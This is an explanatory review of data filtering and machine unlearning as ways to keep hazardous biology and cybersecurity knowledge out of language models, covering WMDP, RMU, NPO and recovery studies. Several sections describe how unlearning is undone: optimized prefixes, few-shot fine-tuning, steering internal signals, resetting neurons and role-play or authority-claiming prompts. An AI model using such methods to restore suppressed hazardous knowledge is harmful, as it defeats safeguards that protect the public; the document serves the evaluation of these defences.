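Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful output. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that being abusive or agreeing to a harmful request requires no precise knowledge, so a model can learn to do either from almost any text. Technical facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can target.

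### What developers report

By August 2025, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pre-training data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of them gave precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they checked the result. Developers therefore regarded filtering as practical, but outsiders could not tell how much hazardous knowledge it kept out of commercial models.

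### Objections to filtering

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, support filtering as one of several layers of protection but doubt that it is enough. They argue that a developer has to identify almost every document that contributes to an ability, and that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. If the developer discovers a gap after training, fixing it by filtering requires removing more data and training the model again.

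The list of terms in *Deep Ignorance* flagged about 98 percent of the sensitive documents in a test set, but most of those documents were scientific papers, or rewritten versions of them, from the same source as the list. The rate could be lower for forum posts or lecture notes. The web text was also mainly English, so the experiment is weak evidence about other languages. Still, a filter may not have to be perfect. If it removes 98 of 100 descriptions of a technique, the remaining two may be too few for the model to learn to use it, as with the invented people who had only one biography each. But larger models may need fewer examples, and a single missed document with a complete protocol could be enough.

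A filter that misses little sensitive text also removes a lot of harmless text. The terms on the list included "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics". In a test set that included ordinary web pages, only 44 percent of the flagged documents were sensitive. The second stage is meant to keep the harmless ones, but it also lets more sensitive documents through. A model could lose its knowledge of virology with little change in its scores on the general tests in the table. When O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology separately, they used school and college questions and left out virology and medical genetics, because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. The effect of filtering on a model's usefulness to a vaccine researcher is therefore unknown.

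The hardest objection to answer is that a capable model may work out what the filter removed. Siddiqui and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems, and the experiment with hidden cities showed a simple case of it. *Deep Ignorance* can't settle the matter because its models were weaker than other open models of their size and its questions mostly tested recall of facts. To find out, researchers would have to filter the training data of a much more capable model and then ask it to plan a procedure or explain why one had failed.

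## What unlearning means for privacy and what it means for safety

The fourth premise also covers unlearning. Privacy researchers developed unlearning to delete particular records, and judged success by comparing the result with a model trained without those records. Safety researchers kept the term and the general approach of making a model forget some things and keep others. But they wanted to remove an ability, regardless of which records it came from, and the guarantees of privacy unlearning did little to help with that. The premise is therefore weaker for unlearning than for data filtering.

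### Deletion rights and the first unlearning method

*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) introduced the term "machine unlearning". The European Union's highest court had recently recognized a "right to be forgotten", and by October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links in response. Cao and Yang pointed out that deleting a record doesn't delete what a system has learned from it. For example, a friend of one of their colleagues borrowed his laptop and searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The colleague kept getting news about the show on his phone, even after he deleted the search record.

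Security was another reason for unlearning. An attacker can add misleading examples to the training data of a malware detector, and the operator then has to undo their effect. Unlearning was therefore never only about privacy, but in all these cases someone could identify the records that had to be removed.

Cao and Yang's method works for programs that learn by adding things up. Suppose a malware detector was trained on 1,000 malicious programs, 300 of which contain a certain feature, and stores both counts. To unlearn one program that has the feature, the operator subtracts 1 from each count. The counts are now 299 and 999, the same as if the detector had never been trained on that program. For one real detector, unlearning took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. Cao and Yang measured how complete the unlearning was by the share of test inputs on which the changed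 system and a retrained one gave the same answer. They warned that retraining may work better when there is a lot of data to forget.

A neural network has no such counts to correct, because every adjustment of its weights depends on all the earlier ones. The problem became more pressing in 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect and gave people a broad right to have companies erase their personal data. Many researchers assumed that this right covers models trained on the data, although *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts still dispute this. Destroying a model over one deletion request would be extreme, and retraining it for every request would be very expensive, so researchers looked for a cheaper way to get the result of retraining.

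### Exact and approximate unlearning

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, defined that result precisely. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the documents, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. It would make no sense to require that the changed model be identical to one particular retrained model. Unlearning is exact if the changed model has the same probability distribution as a model retrained without the deleted data. In symbols, with D for the training data and F for the part to forget, exact unlearning requires that

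Unlearn(Train(D), F) and Train(D without F) have the same distribution.

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference between the two distributions. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, note that researchers can measure the difference in several ways, as long as they always compare with retraining. One common version borrows the inequality of differential privacy. If U is the changed model and T the retrained one, then for every set S of possible models

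Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[T ∈ S] + δ

and the same must hold with U and T exchanged. If ε and δ are both 0, the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5 percent likelier for one model than for the other.

Differential privacy cannot replace deletion, although their formulas are similar. It limits the influence of every record in advance, but as Bourtoule and colleagues point out, some influence remains unless ε is 0, and then the model could not learn anything from its data.

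Neither definition specifies what the model may output. If a person's phone number appears in two documents and a developer perfectly unlearns one of them, the model may still give out the number. The developer has met the definition, because a model retrained without that document might also give out the number after learning it from the other one.

### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation needed for exact unlearning by dividing the training data into parts called shards. They train a separate model on each shard and combine the models' outputs by vote. A document influences only the model for its own shard, so deleting it means retraining only that model. They also add each shard's data in slices during training and save the weights before each new slice, so retraining can start from the last save before the deleted document was added.

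With 100 shards, deleting one document requires retraining one shard, or about 1 percent of the original work. Suppose now that a developer has to delete 50 documents scattered at random. A given shard escapes a single deletion with probability 0.99, and escapes all 50 with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. On average, about 40 of the 100 shards therefore need retraining. For S shards and K documents the formula is

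expected number of shards to retrain = S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ)

| Documents to delete | Shards to retrain, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 63.4 |
| 300 | 95.1 |
| 1,000 | practically all |

The row for 300 documents agrees with Bourtoule and colleagues' report that their method stops saving time when the number of deletions reaches about three times the number of shards.

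This limit hardly matters for privacy. Bourtoule and colleagues cite evidence that deletion requests concern about one record in a million. It does matter for removing a hazardous subject, which can involve far more documents. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.4 percent of the web documents, about 84,000 times the share affected by deletion requests. Deleting so many scattered documents affects every shard, so the developer has to retrain everything.

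Sharding could still help if the documents were grouped together. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping records that people are likely to want deleted, such as those of users in a country where deletion requests are common. A developer could similarly put all its virology papers into a few shards. But it would have to identify the papers before training, and it could then leave them out instead.

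Sharding also makes models less accurate, because each one learns from less data. On a simple task with shopping records, unlearning with 20 shards was 4.63 times as fast as retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, unlearning was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Bogen and colleagues add that developers have to plan for such methods before training, so nobody can apply them to an existing model such as Llama 3. They also say the methods are very expensive for models of that size.

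### From extraction to unlearning in language models

*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, October 2022) is the direct link between extraction research and unlearning in language models. It starts from the GPT-2 extraction study and the finding that larger models memorize more. Jang, Yoon and colleagues wanted to remove specific passages from a finished model without retraining it. Their method, gradient ascent, uses the same loss as ordinary training but adjusts the weights in the opposite direction, so that the tokens of a chosen passage become less probable.

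Jang and colleagues took their passages from the Training Data Extraction Challenge, a set of 15,000 pieces of the Pile that are fairly easy to extract. Each is 200 tokens long. They applied the method to three GPT-Neo models and used two measures of memorization to decide when to stop:

- Memorization accuracy is the share of tokens in the passage that the model predicts correctly as its first choice, given all the tokens before them.
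- Extraction likelihood tests longer output. The model continues the passage from many different starting points, and the measure is the average share of 10-token runs in its output that also occur in the real continuation.

They counted passages as forgotten when both measures fell below the model's average on 10,000 passages that were not in its training data. These are the results for forgetting 32 passages at once:

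| Model | Memorization accuracy, before and after | Average on unseen text | Extraction likelihood, before and after | Average on unseen text | Score on nine general tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million weights | 77.4%, 27.4% | 29.9% | 30.9%, 1.0% | 5.0% | 43.4%, 39.9% |
| 1.3 billion weights | 92.2%, 30.4% | 33.3% | 67.6%, 1.9% | 5.7% | 49.8%, 49.7% |
| 2.7 billion weights | 93.4%, 31.0% | 34.0% | 70.4%, 1.6% | 5.5% | 52.3%, 51.9% |

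The larger models lost little of their general ability on these tests, though the middle-sized one became noticeably worse at dialogue. Before unlearning, it could recite a list of a publisher's addresses from the end of a book. Afterwards, it reproduced only about 3 percent of the text, and its output soon became nonsense.

These measures let researchers check for forgetting, but they don't establish exact or even approximate unlearning. Jang and colleagues compared the model's performance on the passage with its performance on unseen text. They did not retrain a model without the passage. A retrained model might still complete the passage, because near-copies can survive elsewhere in the data. The extraction likelihood also ended well below the level for unseen text, so gradient ascent may have made the passage less likely than it would have been if the model had never seen it.

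Two results from Jang and colleagues suggest that the method would not extend easily to a whole subject. Forgetting 128 passages at once substantially damaged the models, although forgetting them in four successive groups of 32 caused almost no harm. The damage also depended on the kind of text. When the 1.3-billion-weight model forgot eight passages at a time, its average score on the general tests fell by 0.4 points for Enron emails, 2.8 points for biomedical papers and 4.5 points for patent descriptions. Jang and colleagues suggest that structured text, such as lists of email addresses, is easier to forget without damage than ordinary prose. Much hazardous knowledge comes from scientific papers, which are mostly prose.

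They called their method "knowledge unlearning", although what they made the models forget was particular strings of text.

### Hazardous knowledge as the target

In March 2024, Li, Pan and colleagues published *The WMDP Benchmark*, which tests unlearning on hazardous knowledge itself. These safety researchers came from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and many other organizations. The last author, Dan Hendrycks, was first author of the 2021 safety agenda, and co-author Ariel Herbert-Voss had worked on the GPT-2 extraction study. The team wanted to protect models that companies offer online. A model that lacks the knowledge needed for an attack can't help with it, even if someone gets past the model's safety training.

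WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, and the version published at a conference later that year had 3,668. Experts wrote the questions by working through the stages of an attack and asking what an attacker would need to know. Publishing a list of dangerous questions would help attackers, so the experts asked about knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as research that has to come before designing a new virus.

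Li and colleagues tested whether these questions are a fair substitute. While writing the biology part, they had removed 122 questions as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. The researchers also warned that a high score doesn't make a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

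The unlearning method that accompanied the questions is now called RMU, for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It needs two collections of text. For biology, the forget collection consisted of scientific papers that the question writers had used, and the retain collection was ordinary text from Wikipedia. As Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write it, training minimizes

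L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget = average over forget texts of Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain texts of Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the changed model's internal state at token t, a long list of numbers that one layer passes to the next, and h₀(t) is the original model's state at the same token. The vector u points in a random direction, and c sets its length. The forget term makes the changed model's state on hazardous text resemble this random vector, which carries no information about the text. The retain term keeps its state on harmless text close to the original model's. α sets the balance between the two terms.

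The first version of the method, which Li and colleagues called CUT, had the same two terms but did not use a random direction. They gave the original model the sentences "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", subtracted the second internal state from the first, and pushed the model in that direction on hazardous text. CUT produced these scores, where guessing would give 25 percent on every test:

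| Model | Biology questions | Computer security questions | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi 34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi 34B, after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Three existing unlearning methods did worse than CUT on Zephyr. The best of them on biology reduced the score only to 45.2 percent and removed more general knowledge than CUT did. Li and colleagues did not apply CUT to chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model.

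Unlearning also did some damage that the average score for general knowledge doesn't show. Scores on college biology and computer science held up, but those on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the targets, dropped sharply. The model would therefore be less useful to a vaccine researcher or someone defending a network, so Li and colleagues proposed giving approved users the original.

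RMU has been less effective on some newer models. Atil and colleagues combined forgetting and retained ability in one score between 0 and 1. RMU raised this score from 0.28 to 0.40 for Mistral 7B, but by at most 0.01 for models of similar size from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. Part of the reason may be the setting of α, since they found that its best value varies widely between models. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes another drawback, which is that researchers cannot read what RMU has done from the changed weights and have to infer it from tests.

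### Influence of data and ability of the model

Unlearning succeeds for privacy when the specified data no longer influence the model, and for safety when the model no longer has a particular capability, regardless of what taught it. A method can meet either standard without meeting the other.

Suppose that a developer trains a model on 50 papers that describe a dangerous technique, and one author then withdraws permission to use their paper. The developer retrains the model without it. This is perfect unlearning by the privacy standard, but the model can explain the technique as well as before. If the developer instead applies RMU and the model can no longer answer questions about the technique, a safety team might be satisfied, but the developer has not shown that the paper no longer influences the model.

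A safety success can be an error under the privacy standard. Yoon, Jun and No stress that unlearning should preserve any ability that a model retrained without the deleted data would still have. A developer who deletes one paper and suppresses the whole technique it describes removes more than that standard allows. The safety standard permits this as long as the model remains useful for other things.

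Li and colleagues were aware that unlearning for safety differs from unlearning for privacy. They did not give their method the test questions, because they wanted it to remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge using only a sample of it. In privacy unlearning, the list of records to delete is normally complete, so the method doesn't need to generalize from it.

The two aims coincide if the data to forget include every document that contributes to the ability. Retraining without those documents is then the same as data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are thus close to the privacy definition's reference model, and they still scored roughly ten points above guessing on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Li and colleagues used different models and a different selection of questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But the result makes it doubtful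 that a retrained model would score near 25 percent. Such a low score may mean that the unlearning method has disrupted the model's answers on the subject, including those it could have guessed or worked out.

### The dispute over the word

Bogen and colleagues, a group of 37 researchers in computing, law and policy, argue that using the word "unlearning" for both privacy and safety aims misleads people about what the methods can do. They distinguish removal, which keeps specified training data from influencing the model, from suppression, which makes unwanted output less likely. Removal works on a list of documents. It can't target a general idea, such as how to make a toxic molecule, because no procedure determines which documents belong on the list. Suppression can target an idea but can't guarantee that the model will never express it. They think suppression methods have more in common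 with safety training than with unlearning.

One of their examples shows that removing data from a training set may not keep related content out of a model's output. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, used only openly licensed images. The training data contained no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, so by one reasonable definition of the data, removal was complete. But it did include visitors' photographs of the kind people take at Disney World, and the program still draws a recognizable Mickey Mouse when asked.

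Policy documents have already mixed the privacy and safety meanings of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues quote a claim from an international report for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul that unlearning can help remove a model's ability to assist people in making biological weapons. A reader who knows the term from privacy law might expect a guarantee comparable to deletion, but the methods available then only lowered models' scores on tests.

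Yoon, Jun and No would reserve "unlearning" for deleting specified data, with retraining as the reference. They call what WMDP measures "capability suppression" and classify RMU as a way of confusing the model about certain inputs. Their definition would also exclude some privacy research, such as the gradient ascent of Jang and colleagues. To show why the distinction matters for evaluation, they give the example of a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical solutions without permission and later has to unlearn them. If the test is whether the model still reproduces those solutions, it could pass by refusing, yet keep all the mathematical skill it gained from them.

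There are good reasons to keep the broader word. Privacy law doesn't always require removal. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that Google could meet its obligations by keeping certain links out of search results within the EU, without deleting the underlying data. Inferred knowledge is a problem for privacy too. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without a person's records that can still guess the person's health from an address and data about similar people. To prevent that guess, a privacy researcher has to suppress an ability, just as a safety researcher does.

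The methods also share a structure. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, describes most of them as a balance between a term for forgetting and a term for retaining. In gradient ascent, the forget term makes chosen text less probable, and in RMU it scrambles the model's internal states. Researchers who find a better way to protect retained abilities can try it for both privacy and safety. Xu and colleagues use "unlearning" broadly but have separate terms for deleting a record, suppressing an answer and changing the weights to remove an influence. Atil and colleagues also treat unlearning as a family of problems. They found that an objective like RMU's reduced toxic language by only 2 to 3 percent, compared with 6 to 24 percent for one designed to reduce it.

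Yoon, Jun and No accept the separate terms "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" as a compromise, provided that each has its own standard of evidence. The evidence for data unlearning is similarity to a retrained model. For hazardous knowledge, a low score on a fixed list of questions is not enough, because an attacker can rephrase the questions or, with access to the weights, train the model further.

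## Whether unlearning removes hazardous knowledge or hides it

Most unlearning methods that researchers have tested hide hazardous knowledge but leave much of it in the weights. Researchers showed this by recovering the knowledge with steps that could not have taught it to the model. The evidence is strong for facts learned in pre-training, but there is little evidence about skills. Unlearning therefore has much the same weakness as safety training, although it can still make knowledge harder to reach.

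### The first tests

The first doubts about deletion concerned single facts. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?* (2023), Patil, Hase and Bansal studied how to defend a model against "extraction attacks" after someone has tried to delete a fact from it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cites their work as evidence that knowledge can survive such an attempt.

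In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (February 2024), Lynch, Guo and colleagues tested a method that Eldan and Russinovich had used to make a model forget the world of Harry Potter. Several techniques brought the information back, including simply changing the format of the questions, according to the account in Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). Lynch and colleagues also read the internal states of unlearned models directly, and extracted about as much knowledge from them as from the original models.

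A month later, Li and colleagues published the WMDP questions and reported tests of RMU, their method of scrambling a model's internal state on hazardous text. RMU withstood some attacks, but further training easily undid it, so it could not protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

Their result was also ambiguous, because a model that answers questions about viruses after training on papers about viruses may have relearned the answers from those papers. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, reduced this ambiguity by training on only a little data, some of it loosely related to what the model was meant to have forgotten. This was enough to reverse the effects of unlearning.

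### Unlearning compared with refusal training

In September 2024, Łucki and colleagues asked whether unlearning protects a model any better than training it to refuse. They compared three versions of Zephyr 7B: the RMU version that Li and colleagues had published, one they made with negative preference optimization (NPO), and one they trained to refuse hazardous questions, as in ordinary safety training. NPO is a relative of gradient ascent that makes unwanted answers less probable than they were in the original model.

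They scored the models on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. For each question, they took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, so a model could not lower its score by refusing. The original model scored 64.4 percent, and guessing would give 25 percent. These are the scores after various attempts to bring the knowledge back:

| Treatment | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
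| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from the model's inner layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Removing a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Putting specially optimized text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Changing the internal signals | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Training on 5 examples of the forgotten material | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Training on 10 examples of other material | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

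New learning can't easily explain the results in the last row. Ten examples unrelated to the tested knowledge restored almost all of the RMU model's score, and its general knowledge hardly changed. With 1,000 such examples, all three versions recovered completely. The examples can't have contained the answers to hundreds of questions about hazardous biology, so those answers must still have been in the weights.

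RMU was easier to undo than refusal training with most of these methods. The exception was reading answers from the inner layers, where the RMU model scored close to chance. A tester who had tried only that method would have concluded that RMU had removed the knowledge.

NPO was the most resistant method, and Łucki and colleagues took this as a sign that it might remove some knowledge. But it also damaged the model more than RMU did. On a test of general knowledge, the original model scored 58.1 percent, the RMU version 57.1 and the NPO version 52.1. Part of NPO's resistance could therefore come from this damage.

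The recovered scores are weaker evidence of how useful the model would be to an attacker. After RMU, a model writes gibberish when it encounters hazardous text. The optimized text could restore its ability to hold a conversation, but its answers to the WMDP questions were then often wrong and overconfident. Picking the right option from four is also easier than explaining a procedure. Łucki and colleagues left the computer security questions out of their main results because the original model scored too close to the unlearned models on them to measure recovery reliably.

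### How to tell recovery from new teaching

Deeb and Roger, working in the MATS programme and at Redwood Research, wanted a test that would allow much more retraining without teaching the model the answers. Earlier researchers had measured how quickly an unlearned model relearned the material. Deeb and Roger object that nobody knows how fast relearning must be to show that the model had kept the knowledge. A model might relearn the material in 200 training steps because it still holds the knowledge, or because the material is easy to learn.

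Their solution is to use facts that are independent of one another. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option multiple-choice questions, each about when a different railway station opened, and gets 90 right. A developer then applies an unlearning method to all 100 facts, and the score falls to 25, the level expected from guessing.

A tester now picks 80 stations at random, trains the unlearned model on their opening years, and asks it about the other 20. One station's opening year does not reveal another's, so the training does not contain the answers. If the weights no longer encode them either, the model should get about 5 of the 20 right by guessing. If it gets 16, it must still have held most of these years, because the chance of guessing that many is less than one in two million.

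Training on 80 stations can bring back correct answers about the other 20 because the developer applied the unlearning method to all of them together. The model may have learned a general tendency to answer questions about stations badly. Training on some stations would weaken this tendency, so the model would also answer questions about the rest correctly.

The test works only if the facts are independent. To check this, the tester can give the same training to a model that never knew any of the opening years. If that model gets 10 of the last 20 right, the questions are unsuitable because there must be a pattern in the data. For example, the stations along a line may have opened one after another.

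Deeb and Roger call the 80 training facts T and the 20 held-out facts V. They measure the result as

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after training on T

If the original model gets 18 of the 20 right after the same training, the recovery rate in the example is 16/18, or 89 percent. This overstates how much knowledge survived, because both scores include correct guesses. A model with no knowledge left would get 5 right by guessing and still have a recovery rate of 28 percent. Subtracting those 5 from both scores in the example gives 11/13, or 85 percent.

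They also give an exact definition of complete removal. Let θ be the weights before unlearning, U(θ) the weights afterwards, and Y the correct answer to a question. The method has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the training data would have been different and so would the original weights. After complete removal, nobody could tell from the weights which of the two years had been in the data. Unlike the privacy definition of unlearning, this one concerns an answer that many records may contain.

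Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so they use accuracy on V as a substitute. They imagine a contest in which the developer looks for the unlearning method U that does best against the strongest attack:

U* = argmin_U max_Attack E[accuracy on V after an attack that uses U(θ) and T]

E is the average over random ways of dividing the facts. The attack used was the retraining described above, so a stronger one might recover more.

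### What the independent-facts test found

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and used three sets of facts that the model had learned in pre-training. The first was twentieth-century events and their years. The second came from a broad test of academic knowledge, which they divided into subjects with little in common. The third was a selection of WMDP questions, leaving out those that tested a skill or relied on the same information as another question. For each set, they retrained the model on 628 questions and held back another 157.

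They tested RMU, gradient ascent combined with a term that protects other knowledge, and training on wrong answers. To exclude cases where unlearning seemed to work only because it had damaged the model, they considered only versions that had lost at most 5 percent of their accuracy on material the model was supposed to retain. Every method had a recovery rate of at least 88 percent on all three sets.

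Unlearning may be incomplete because developers try to preserve the model's other knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested this by making RMU much stronger. Even when accuracy on the retained material had dropped to 25 percent, retraining still brought back much of the model's knowledge of the years, so RMU had badly damaged the model's other knowledge without fully removing the facts.

The result was different for facts the model had learned late. Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years at random, taught them to the model by fine-tuning, and applied the same three methods. RMU again left most of the knowledge recoverable. The recovery rate for the other two was below 35 percent, so the model's accuracy after retraining can't have been above 35 percent. A model that had never been taught these facts reached 31.2 percent after the same retraining. The two methods had therefore removed nearly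 all the knowledge this test could detect.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make the changes easy to reverse. This explanation is tentative because they had only one set of facts taught by fine-tuning. If it is right, it affects much of the research on unlearning, because researchers often test methods by teaching a model invented facts and then trying to remove them. A method could pass such a test and still fail to remove hazardous knowledge learned in pre-training.

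Deeb and Roger checked whether their test could detect hidden knowledge by building a model that they knew contained it. They taught the model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98 percent of the questions correctly. They then applied unlearning only to the second half, which left the layers that had learned the birthdays unchanged. Accuracy fell to 35 percent on the birthdays the model was meant to forget but stayed at 82 percent on those it was meant to keep. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the birthdays it was meant to forget to 83 percent.

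A high recovery rate therefore shows that knowledge is still in the weights. The knowledge could also remain when the rate is low, because an unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering some would not uncover the rest. The test also doesn't cover skills, because a tester can't divide an ability such as writing code into independent parts. Practising some parts would improve the others. The test therefore leaves open whether unlearning can remove the ability to plan an attack.

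Much hazardous knowledge is also linked to other facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found, in tests on encyclopedic facts, that a model could often infer a seemingly forgotten fact from related facts it still had, even when it was not very confident of them. Completely removing an answer from the weights would not prevent this.

### Evidence from inside the models

The studies of 2023 and 2024 each tested a few methods and showed that knowledge came back, but they mostly did not explain how the methods had hidden it. Łucki and colleagues describe a broader benchmark by Che, Casper and colleagues, first presented at a workshop in 2024, that tested eight ways of removing abilities against a set of existing attacks. All eight were vulnerable, to different degrees.

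In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study they did in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They examined published models that other researchers had trained to forget the material behind WMDP's computer security questions. They compared individual neurons, the network's calculating units, before and after unlearning, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge.

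The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). In the usual test, where a model chooses A, B, C or D, some of the unlearned models scored close to 25 percent. Shone and Dunlap then left out the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of 23 unlearned models, the correct answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning. This test involved no further training, so the models could not have relearned the answers.

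The methods hid the knowledge in two ways. Some caused text about computer security to disrupt the model's calculations, as RMU is designed to do. The methods that looked most successful in the multiple-choice test worked this way. With others, including gradient ascent and NPO, the model seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it shortly before the output. These methods made certain neurons, which are active on all kinds of text, 3 to 50 times as active as before.

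Shone and Dunlap also reversed some of the changes. In a few models, they returned dozens of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state, and some of the correct answers moved back to first place. For two unlearning methods, they removed a single direction in which unlearning had shifted the model's internal signals. The correct answer then ranked first for 72–84 percent of questions, up from 32–47 percent.

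Resetting neurons copies something back from the original model, so in principle it could restore knowledge that unlearning had removed. But a few dozen neurons are unlikely to contain the answers to many unrelated questions. The more serious gap is that this test can't show whether the other 9 models lost the knowledge or their calculations are too disrupted for the test to find it.

### The Microsoft and Massachusetts study

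A week later, on November 30, 2026, Microsoft Research announced similar findings in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*. In the underlying paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, report recovering supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3 percent of tests. They varied only the prompts, without changing the weights of the unlearned models, and did not use hazardous knowledge.

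The facts come from TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on all of them, then applied unlearning to the 40 questions about two of the authors. The unlearning scored well on the benchmark's measure, forget quality, which compares the model's behaviour on the forgotten authors with that of a model trained only on the others. A score near 1 means that the two models are hard to distinguish.

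They then asked each question in eight ways, such as by having the model play a role or by claiming special authority. Another language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. A separate model scored how much of the correct answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.2 counted as successes.

| Method | Forget quality | Successful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
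| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |

SimNPO is a simpler form of NPO, and AltPO also rewards the model for giving plausible alternative answers. For all four methods, the success rate was within 15 percentage points of the rate without unlearning.

These percentages probably overstate how many facts were recovered. One researcher read ten responses without knowing the judge's scores and agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge counted a wrong answer as a success. One author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer, but the judge gave 0.739 to a response that described them as an architect and a journalist.

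Some answers are also easy to guess. The paper's main example of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model never trained on this author might give the same answer because of his name. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often their prompts succeed with such a model, so readers can't tell how far 72.8 percent is above the rate expected from guessing. Deeb and Roger measured this rate for their own test, using a model that had never learned the birthdays.

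Some facts clearly survived. After NPO, the model reproduced a long sentence about another author's parents and writing style word for word, which it could not have done by guessing. The researchers hardly needed elaborate prompts, since asking for the full factual answer succeeded at least 77.5 percent of the time. But when they translated the plain questions into seven languages, only 2.95 percent of responses counted as leaks. They scored these responses with a different measure, based on shared words, which they had not checked against human judgement.

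Together, the results show that a model can have a forget quality of 0.999 and still give some of the answers. If Deeb and Roger are right, TOFU's facts should be relatively easy to remove because they come from fine-tuning. But the headline figure of 84.3 percent is weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's 88 percent, because a language model did the scoring and there is no baseline for guessing.

### Methods that resist relearning

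Some developers have tried to build unlearning methods that withstand further training, but early attempts withstood only some kinds. Deeb and Roger tested one called RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representation of harmful material. After trying a wide range of training settings, they reached the same accuracy with the protected model as with the unprotected one. Another method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), was vulnerable to a common form of fine-tuning that uses less compute, as its developers had found.

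DareU, a newer unlearning method, resisted relearning better than several older ones. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed TOFU facts from a Llama 2 model and then trained it on those facts again. Models treated with gradient ascent or NPO rapidly regained the facts. The DareU model resisted more strongly, though not as strongly as a model retrained without the facts.

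The comparison with a retrained model is valuable because it shows how quickly a model without the knowledge would learn it, a baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing in tests of relearning speed. But the facts were again learned in fine-tuning, so the test can't show how DareU would perform on hazardous biology learned in pre-training.

Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either, because a developer can make a model hard to train while leaving its knowledge in place. TAR seems to be an example. According to 凤凰网, Shone and Dunlap found that TAR suppresses answers near the output, as gradient ascent does, and makes some neurons hundreds of times as active as before.

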